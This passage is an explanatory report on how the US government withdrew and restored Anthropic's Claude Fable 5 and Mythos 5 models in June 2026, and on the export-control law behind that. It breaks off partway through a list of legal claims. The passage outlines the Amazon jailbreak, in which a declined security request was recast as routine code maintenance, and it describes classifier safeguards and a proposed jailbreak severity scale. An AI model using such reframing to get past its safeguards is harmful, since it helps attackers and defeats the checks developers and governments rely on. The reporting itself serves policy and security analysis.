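# Who decides when an AI model is released, withdrawn or restored in the United States: disputes between the government and developers

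## What a release decision is and who takes part in it

In the United States, the company that builds an AI model has normally decided when to release it, who may use it and for what. During 2026 the federal government intervened in several of those decisions. On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude chatbot, released two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday it received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including its own employees. Because Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

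Little of this is disputed. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed that Commerce sent the letter. Press reports said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued it himself. When the controls were lifted on 30 June, Anthropic announced it and Lutnick confirmed it, as Bove (2026) reported in *Fortune*. However, the government did not publish the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted at the time, so the public has its wording only from Anthropic.

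### The parts of a release decision

A release decision covers five choices: whether to release a model in the first place, who may use it, what they may use it for, whether to withdraw it (take it out of use) and whether to restore it (make it available again). A developer or a government can change one of these without changing the others.

Anthropic had made such a decision two months earlier about Claude Mythos Preview, and announced it as its own. It began using an early version internally on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. Its staff then found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, reports the model's abilities and safety tests and gives these skills as the main reason for keeping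 it off general sale. The company offered the model to a limited set of partners that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only, in a programme called Project Glasswing. A footnote in the card adds that the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own rules for dangerous models, did not require these limits on the release.

Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model did not stay a private matter for long. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes David Sacks, an investor who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers. Sacks complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". By holding the model back, Anthropic had told officials that some models were too dangerous to sell freely, and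 officials could then form their own view of who should restrict them.

The parts of a release decision can be settled separately, as happened with the June models. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company sold it to the general public as Fable 5, with heavy safeguards, and gave it to Glasswing partners as Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards. It split the September release in the same way, with Fable 5.1 on general sale and Mythos 5.1 limited to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Access to the June models was also restored in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, while Fable 5 stayed offline until 1 July.

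So often no single party makes the decision. When OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched its model GPT-5.6 that same week, it set the prices and built the safeguards, and the government cleared the first customers.

### Hosted models and open weights

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) describes model weights as the billions of numbers that make up a model and let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. Developers make models available in two ways. With hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's or a cloud company's servers, which run the model and return an answer when a user sends a request. Anthropic sells its models this way, both directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Google Cloud, for instance, offered Mythos Preview to selected customers. With open weights, the developer publishes the weights for people to download.

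A company that hosts a model can withdraw it by refusing requests. If the company publishes the weights instead, it makes nearly all of the release decision at that point, because it cannot recall them. It can delete the download page, but copies already downloaded will keep working on machines it does not control, and anyone who has a copy can make more. It also cannot choose who uses the model afterwards, except through a licence that it would have to enforce in court, one violator at a time.

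Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August, citing unnamed sources, that the administration's framework for testing advanced models before release covers only closed-source models. One would expect a government worried about dangerous models to look hardest at open ones, because nobody can undo their release. Officials may have written the framework around the models they had been arguing about, all of which were hosted.

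Hosting also lets a developer put safeguards around a model and change them later. Anthropic trains its models to decline dangerous requests and reviews past usage for patterns of misuse. It also runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that check conversations as they happen and block what looks harmful. It deliberately sets them to leave a margin for error, so they block many harmless requests too. Because the classifiers are separate from the model, the company can replace them without changing the weights. A developer and a government can therefore negotiate changes to the classifiers as an alternative to withdrawing the model. Anthropic trained a new classifier before Fable 5 came back. Someone who holds the weights, however, can run the model without a classifier and retrain it to stop refusing requests.

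A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should block. A narrow jailbreak works in few cases, and a universal one works across many. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks, and it reported on 30 June that nobody had found a universal one for Fable 5. The company has an obvious interest in saying so. But the industry does lack an agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is, so a government has no agreed threshold for acting on one.

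### Three meanings of "the last word"

The "last word" is the power to settle a release decision when the developer and the government disagree. The phrase conflates three questions that can have different answers: who has the legal authority, who can act in practice, and who ought to decide.

Rozenshtein thought the Commerce Department had a plausible legal framework on its face for the June letter, though he found it far from clear that using a model remotely counts as an export. In practice, only Anthropic and its cloud partners could shut the model off. The threat of government penalties was enough for Anthropic to obey the order the same evening, even though it thought the order was mistaken. Anthropic wrote in its statement that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and complained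 that this order did not meet that standard.

OpenAI did much the same with GPT-5.6. It did what the administration asked but said publicly that the arrangement should not become the long-term default. A company's compliance is therefore poor evidence that it accepts the government's right to decide.

Open weights reverse the June situation. Even if Congress gave an agency complete authority over a model whose weights had been published, the agency would have no central service to switch off.

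### Order, request and purchase

How a developer can respond to government pressure depends on the role in which the government is acting. When it acts as a regulator, it gives orders. An order must be authorized by statute and carries penalties, and the company can challenge it in court. The June letter was an order of this kind.

The government acts as a petitioner when it makes a request of a developer. A request needs no statute, and on paper the developer may refuse. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI described the limited launch of GPT-5.6 as voluntary. The Information reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". In September the White House reportedly asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from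 the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, until American officials had reviewed them. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) gave the reason as making sure that US systems were secure first. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gives "Because they're American companies" as the reason.

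The government can bargain over terms like any other customer. The Department of War wanted a contract that would let it use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. When the two sides could not agree, the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that shuts a supplier out of certain government purchasing. When a developer loses a customer, even one as large as the government, its model stays on sale to everyone else.

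These roles can follow one another quickly. According to Sacks, whose account Rozenshtein relays, officials first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw in Fable 5 or pull the model, and imposed export controls only after the company refused. OpenAI received its own request less than two weeks later. Someone there very likely had Anthropic's case in mind.

### The federal bodies

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies their role in these disputes. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026, a week before Fable 5 went on sale, to set up a voluntary pre-release review of the most capable models.

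- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the Commerce Department's export-control agency. It can send a company an "is informed" letter, a notice that a given export now needs a licence, with immediate effect and no public consultation. Lawyers think the June letter was probably one of these.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also sits in Commerce, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, as EY explains. It tests models under voluntary agreements and cannot block a release. In May it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the developers it has agreements with, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Its researchers later tested Fable 5's safeguards, old and new, and by Anthropic's account agreed that both were extremely strong.
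- The Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House, coordinates cybersecurity policy. Under the June order its director helps design the voluntary review and advises on which models it should cover.
- The Office of Science and Technology Policy, also in the White House, is the base of the president's science adviser, who has the same advisory part.
- The Department of War, the name the Department of Defense has used since September 2025, buys AI models for the military. It also contains the National Security Agency, whose director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" under the June order.

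The Department of War is in an awkward position because it had a contract dispute with Anthropic and also houses the official who decides whether Anthropic's next model falls under the review.

### No general licence

No US statute requires a general licence for AI models, and developers can release them without a federal agency's permission. Under section 3(c) of Trump's June order, nothing in the order's provisions on model release authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement.

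Earlier rules came closer to requiring a licence to release a model, but did not require one. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. A company that had reported its results could release its model. President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, in January 2025.

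The AI Diffusion Rule was an export control that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued on 15 January 2025, in the last week of Biden's term. Much of it concerned advanced chips, but it also added a control on model weights, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the weight control applied only to certain advanced closed-weight models. It would have been the first US export control on model weights, according to the law firm Steptoe. Companies had until 15 May to comply. Two days before that deadline, BIS announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that officials would not enforce the rule and that a regulation formally rescinding it would follow.

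Even if it had taken effect, the rule would have controlled only the movement of the file, which users of a hosted model never receive. The letter of June 2026, which by Anthropic's description barred foreigners from using the models at all, therefore went much further than a rule the same administration had dropped as too burdensome.

Just Security observed that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have no option except one-off private directives. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told *Fortune* that the result was "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". A White House official said the voluntary framework was complete by its August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but on 10 September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished.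 Later that month, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord's commitments as voluntary, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says they cover internal controls, audits and board oversight.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Government's role | Source |
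|---|---|---|---|
| February | The Department of War designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk | Customer | Just Security |
| 7 April | Anthropic limits Mythos Preview to selected partners | None announced | Anthropic |
| 5 May | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agree to government testing | Petitioner | Axios |
| 2 June | Trump orders a voluntary review of models before release | Petitioner | Federal Register |
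| 12 June | Anthropic takes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline after the Commerce letter | Regulator | Anthropic |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to customers the government has cleared | Petitioner | Roytburg and Nolan |
| 26 June | The government lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again | Regulator | Anthropic |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls; Fable 5 returns the next day | Regulator | Anthropic |
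| 25 September (reported) | The White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers | Petitioner | Reuters |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord | Petitioner | Hiscott and Hendrycks |

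## Withdrawal and restoration: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

The order of 12 June 2026 was the first government intervention to take an AI model out of general use, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Customers had Claude Fable 5 for a little over three days, lost access that Friday evening and regained it on 1 July. Anthropic and the Trump administration agree on most of the dates but disagree about how dangerous the flaw was and whether Anthropic refused to fix it.

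### From the launch to the letter

Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale on Tuesday 9 June. *Behold Mythos!*, DeepLearning.AI's report on the launch, gives the price for software developers as $10 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic expected people to attack the safeguards, and later wrote that it had doubled the number of staff working on them in the month before the launch by moving people from other teams. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the British AI Security Institute and private organisations had helped to test the safeguards for thousands of hours. The company had warned at the launch that narrow jailbreaks would probably get through.

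People close to Anthropic say the administration knew the release was coming. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source who said the company had notified the government several times and heard no objection. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* carries a Reuters report in which a person close to the company made the stronger claim that the government had approved the release.

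Officials already had a grievance about an earlier model, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected partners. According to a *Washington Post* report cited in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Anthropic sent the government a list of 111 more organisations that would get access, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. The company later told officials that it had added about 50 others, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. Other reports named the firm as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China.

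A source close to Anthropic said the company cut the firm off quickly when the government asked. However, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House says it first threatened Anthropic with export controls over this episode. The *Post* also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 went on sale. So officials were considering export controls before anyone told them about a jailbreak.

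The jailbreak report came from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards while testing it in its first days on sale, and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else, two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan. The officials suggested he tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, and added that the hacking abilities of every leading model worried him. Axios' sources say that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Amazon will not discuss what it tells governments, but Anthropic confirmed on 30 June that Amazon researchers had written the report.

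Accounts of what happened on the Friday conflict. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, gave the administration's account on X the next day, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* summarises it. Sacks said that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, declined either to fix the flaw or to take the model down, and that the administration then imposed the controls "reluctantly". An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details.

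A source familiar with the administration's thinking said that Anthropic at first did nothing, on the ground that this was "not a real issue". The source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a *Politico* report that Amodei resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. Anthropic said publicly that the finding was too minor to justify a recall. Most likely the company declined to withdraw the model, argued that there was little to fix, and did not regard that as a refusal to resolve the problem.

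Anthropic could hardly have taken Sacks's other option, fixing the flaw, within the 90-minute deadline. Its eventual fix required training a new classifier. It could pause access, and did so less than five hours after receiving an order.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and Bloomberg and Reuters soon obtained or saw copies. Bloomberg reported that the company needed a licence "until further notice" before it gave any foreign national access to either model anywhere in the world (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply. Reuters reported that he cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics, and said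 it understood the jailbreak to be the reason. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

### Why a ban on foreign nationals switched off everyone

CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the department did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic shut everyone out because of the deemed-export rule, under which a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's country. Blocking internet traffic from abroad would not have been enough, because the order covered a French engineer on a work visa in Chicago as well as one in Paris.

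A hosting company can usually estimate where a request comes from, but the request does not show the user's citizenship. Nationality was even harder to check for business customers, since one company account can serve staff of many nationalities through software built on top of the model. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients to find every product that could call the two models and to check whether foreign employees or contractors could reach the models through those products. Because violations carried criminal penalties and there was no grace period, a filter that worked most of the time would still have left Anthropic at risk of those penalties.

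Officials probably did not mind the result. If the Anthropic source's account of the 1 p.m. call is right, they had asked for both models to be taken down before they mentioned foreigners. Export controls are aimed at foreign access, and lawyers dispute whether they even cover remote use. But when a developer cannot tell its foreign users from its American ones, the controls work much like a power to shut the model down.

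Rozenshtein warned that a control that applied to Anthropic's foreign employees could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The government kept that part of the ban in place for two weeks.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Sacks said the bypass gave access to the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said it exposed a handful of minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

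| Point in dispute | The administration's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| What the bypass reached | Hacking abilities of Mythos that Fable 5's safeguards should have kept from the public | Routine defensive work that the safeguards blocked only as a precaution |
| What it produced | The "operability of a cyber weapon" | A few software vulnerabilities and, in one case, code showing how to exploit one |
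| How other models compare | They fall short of the level at which Mythos became a national security threat | Weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and wrote the same demonstration |
| How Anthropic responded | It dismissed the report and would neither fix nor withdraw the model | It disputed the report's seriousness but did not refuse to resolve the issue |

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, has given the fullest outside description of the report, which Anthropic sent her for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used code with flaws that were already known or that they had planted. Fable 5 declined a direct request to look for security problems but helped with what looked like ordinary maintenance of the same code, and the researchers then did several further steps by hand. Moussouris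 did not consider this a bypass of the safeguards, because people who defend software need to do this kind of work.

Anthropic ran its own comparison and reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found. Every model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one exploit demonstration. If this is right, the jailbreak gave attackers no capability that they could not already buy or download for free.

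Anthropic's account changed in one respect. In its statement of 12 June, the company described minor, previously known vulnerabilities and a request to fix flaws in a piece of code. On 30 June it acknowledged that the model had also produced exploit code, which the first statement had not mentioned. Security teams routinely use such code, called a "proof of concept", to understand a flaw and check a repair, but it can also show attackers how to exploit the flaw. Officials who had heard about it had more reason for alarm than the first statement suggested.

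The two sides also assessed the risk differently. Anthropic considered what the jailbroken model had produced and whether people could get it elsewhere. Officials seem to have focused on the model behind the safeguards, which was the same as Mythos 5. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On this view, a small gap in the safeguards matters because someone may find a larger one. Anthropic itself expected people to find universal jailbreaks eventually.

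I think the officials had some reason to worry, but their worry does not justify acting on 12 June in particular. It applied equally on 9 June, when the same model had the same safeguards and the government, by Anthropic's account, raised no objection. Amazon's report should have changed officials' minds only if it showed that the safeguards were weaker than testers had believed, and the available evidence suggests it did not. CAISI's later view that even the original safeguards were strong supports this conclusion, although the public knows of that view only through Anthropic.

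### What outside experts knew

Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, on 14 June. Over 40 people had signed it by that evening, including executives and researchers from Adobe, Zoom, Sophos and Nvidia, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Reuters counted more than 80 signatories the next day. They asked the government to lift the controls, which they said had taken the best tools away from defenders. They argued that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*.

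Stamos told Axios that only the Mythos models, which Anthropic gave to vetted partners, could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous attack. He said that a user could not give Fable 5 the whole core of an operating system and ask for every security bug, and that Amazon was not claiming otherwise.

The number of signatures is weaker evidence than it seems. Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had signed without seeing Amazon's report, and she believed that she was the only outside expert who had read it. The others could judge from experience what such models do and whether rival models do it too, but they could not check the report's specific finding. Moussouris could, though from a copy that one party to the dispute had chosen to give her. She told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026), and she sits on one of the Commerce Department's technical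 advisory committees. Her reading is the best independent evidence available, and it supports Anthropic.

### The return in two steps

Senior technical staff from Anthropic arrived in Washington that weekend, and officials said that Commerce would meet them on Monday 15 June. According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no developer can build. Both models were still offline on the evening of Thursday 18 June, when Herrera and Nolan reported that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. Some websites wrongly give 18 June as the date of the restoration, or wrongly name a procurement statute as its legal basis. The letters that eased and then ended the controls dealt with export licences.

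On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, to say that the company no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to certain organisations. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put their number at more than 100, including major companies and government agencies. The exemption also covered foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic. Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these partners. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list of organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

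Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. Anthropic had always managed the risk from Mythos 5 mainly by choosing who could use it, and now the government approved the list. Fable 5 was available to anyone who paid, so its safety depended much more on its safeguards.

This difference also means that the jailbreak does not fully explain the original order. The letter of 12 June covered both models, but a way around Fable 5's safeguards should matter little to Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and a small set of vetted users. The earlier dispute over the Korean firm, which was about who had access to Mythos, better explains why the order included Mythos 5.

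Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. He wrote on X that the decision followed an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 on its own platforms the next day, and the model returned to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services soon afterwards. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give anyone access, but it wrote on 30 June that it was continuing to coordinate with the government on giving Mythos 5 to the rest of its domestic and international partners.

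### The standard for withdrawal

As far as is known, Lutnick's letter set no threshold that other developers could check their own models against. The risk it cited, use by foreign military intelligence, could apply to almost any capable model that foreigners can reach. The law firm Mayer Brown wrote in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this fear some factual basis, but that it knew of no precedent for using such grounds to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

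Officials gave reporters a more specific rule. One told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, so that the government could make sure its own national security systems were ready. That would at least be a standard that could apply to every company. But Fable 5's capabilities had not increased between Tuesday and Friday.

By then, officials had Amazon's report and disliked how Anthropic had responded to it. They put a good deal of weight on that response. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown "would have never happened" if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the model or pause access. Officials also accused the company of failing to "honor" the executive order of 2 June, which made review before release voluntary. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export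 controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) takes the word "recklessness" in its title from a senior official's description of the company. A regulator may reasonably trust a cooperative company more than a dismissive one, but a developer cannot test a model in advance for how officials will judge the company's conduct.

Lutnick signed the letter, but the White House seems to have made the decision. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials including Bessent decided to cut off access and that Trump signed off soon after, according to Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that the controls had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). The detailed accounts of that Friday in *Fortune* and Axios do not mention CAISI testing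 the jailbreak before the letter went out. If the government's own specialists did assess Amazon's claims that day, they had about 24 hours to do it.

Anthropic had little notice of the order. The 1 p.m. call came less than four and a half hours before the letter, and the company says it received only verbal evidence. It knew about the jailbreak because Amazon had told it promptly, but it lacked a written account of why the government thought the finding so serious, and time to respond. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the developer had received the factual basis for the concern and a chance to remedy it. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) contains twelve such questions, including whether the department had tested other models against the same standard.

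### What changed before the restoration

Anthropic's one documented change to the product was a new classifier, which it trained while working with the government. The classifier blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, a less capable model. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities, so the public still had access to that ability after the classifier removed it from Fable 5.

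Anthropic also made three promises about its conduct, which Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane: to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and to inform it of malicious activity. Anthropic's own list was more concrete. The company offered designated government partners early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, to test before a broad release. It also offered staff and computing power for joint research, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and its threat reports before publication. Anthropic said the list combined existing work with new proposals but did not identify which were new, so it is hard to tell how much it had conceded.

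Most of these promises concern future models and have little to do with the flaw that Amazon found. The government first complained about one product and ended up with a larger role in Anthropic's later releases. Anthropic was able to restore its models without having to build safeguards that nobody can bypass.

Sacks, an adviser, had come close to stating a criterion on 13 June, when he said in a post on X that the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. The new classifier arguably met it. But the post was not a rule, and Lutnick did not say he was applying one. He wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Fox Business noted that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. The four House members had asked for the specific criteria for restoring access and the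 name of whoever would decide, but the department did not announce any criteria with its decision.

Lutnick gave a shorter explanation in September, when Axios asked whether he trusted Amodei: "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side" (Axios, *Lutnick*, 2026). In that remark he judged the company's conduct and did not mention the models.

Anthropic has tried to supply part of the missing standard. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Assessors give each jailbreak a score on four questions:

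- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- For how many different tasks does it work?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily could an attacker find it?

If a jailbreak scores zero on the first question, the assessment stops and the jailbreak rates 0 overall. If, as Anthropic says, other models could reproduce Amazon's finding, it would probably rate 0.

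Developers have reason to like this rule, because a jailbreak's rating falls as rival models improve, even if the jailbroken model behaves exactly as before. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every scanner detects it. This is a sensible way to measure what one jailbreak adds to attackers' abilities. However, the scale settles only part of the June dispute, because it would not satisfy an official concerned about what Mythos could do if its safeguards failed altogether.

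### Costs to customers and foreign staff

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Those users kept access to Anthropic's other models throughout, which limited the damage. Anthropic's foreign employees were among the first affected by the order, since many of them need the models for their work. They waited 14 days for an exemption to use Mythos 5 again. Foreign governments and companies had no date for regaining access, and Semafor reported that European officials were frustrated at how much now depended on decisions in Washington.

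Security teams lost a tool that they had hardly begun to use. The open letter's signatories predicted that this would hurt defenders more than attackers, but they did not measure the harm. Some of the harm continued after the controls ended. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and days after the return some users complained that Fable 5 had become more restrictive. Moussouris had warned in June that trying to block this behaviour would make the model worse at defensive work.

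The most specific claim of harm came from Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada. On 23 June it sued the government in federal court in Washington and asked a judge to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion said that every day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive (Thubron, *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*). This was a litigant's claim, and a bold one given that the product had been on sale for only three days. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to its law firm (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*), so the court never ruled on whether the order was lawful.

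## Export: whether the use of a hosted model can be made to need a licence

It is unclear whether the Commerce Department could lawfully require a licence before foreigners used Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export law plainly covers sending a model's weights abroad, but it is doubtful that it also covers keeping the weights on a company's own servers and sending users only the model's answers. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as expanding laws on the transfer of sensitive technology to cover the mere use of a model.

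### How export controls work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the legal basis for US controls on dual-use products (civilian products that also have military uses). Unlike earlier export statutes, it has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. BIS carries out the Act through the Export Administration Regulations.

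Many controls work through a public list. BIS gives a product a classification number, and exporters can look up whether they need a licence to send it to a given country. Other controls depend on the buyer or the purpose, so even an unlisted product may need a licence if a foreign spy agency is likely to get it. In June 2026, Lutnick had no list entry for model weights to rely on because the administration had dropped the AI Diffusion Rule.

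Congress gave "export" two meanings in the Act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2021). The ordinary one is sending an item out of the United States "in any manner". An item can be a physical product, software or technology, and technology includes information needed to develop, produce or use another item. The other is the deemed export, which covers technology or source code (the human-readable form of a program) that a foreign person receives. BIS counts it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons, and neither are some protected groups such as refugees.

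### How an "is informed" letter binds one company

BIS usually changes the rules by publishing a regulation that applies to everyone. It can instead send a company an "is informed" letter, because Congress authorised the Commerce Secretary to tell a company "individually by specific notice" that it needs a licence. BIS does not have to publish the letter, and the company's competitors may never learn of it. Ignoring a letter carries the same penalties as breaking a published regulation, although HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) calls such letters an informal tool.

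BIS had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. They required American exporters to get a licence to deal with specific customers, and BIS often followed them with public restrictions. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, received such letters as recently as 2025, HSF Kramer notes. An exporter that got one could hold back its shipments to China and keep selling the same chips elsewhere. Anthropic's letter, by contrast, applied worldwide and covered a service that people use over the internet.

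Companies obey first and argue later because the penalties are severe. Someone who wilfully breaks the rules faces a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. In the 2021 edition of the U.S. Code, the maximum civil fine for each violation is $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If officials treated every prompt from a foreign user as a separate violation, a thousand prompts could cost Anthropic $300 million. The department would have to hold a formal hearing before imposing civil fines, but few companies would let their potential fines grow while they waited for one.

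### What the letter of 12 June required

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the letter's legal basis. In it, Lutnick told Amodei that Anthropic needed an individual licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the two models. A re-export moves an item from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes its user or use within the same foreign country. The requirement applied "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", in the wording News Times reproduced. Anthropic had to apply through BIS's online portal, and the requirement was to last until BIS replaced or withdrew it, according to a summary in HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

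Lutnick cited two legal powers. One is 15 C.F.R. 744.22, a regulation meant to keep American products from the military intelligence services of certain countries. The other is 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), a section of the 2018 Act on emerging technologies. The department did not answer Reuters' questions about its authority, the Miami Herald reported, so outside lawyers have had to reconstruct its reasoning from the letter. To cover ordinary users, the government would have to defend these claims:

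1. The models are controlled technology.
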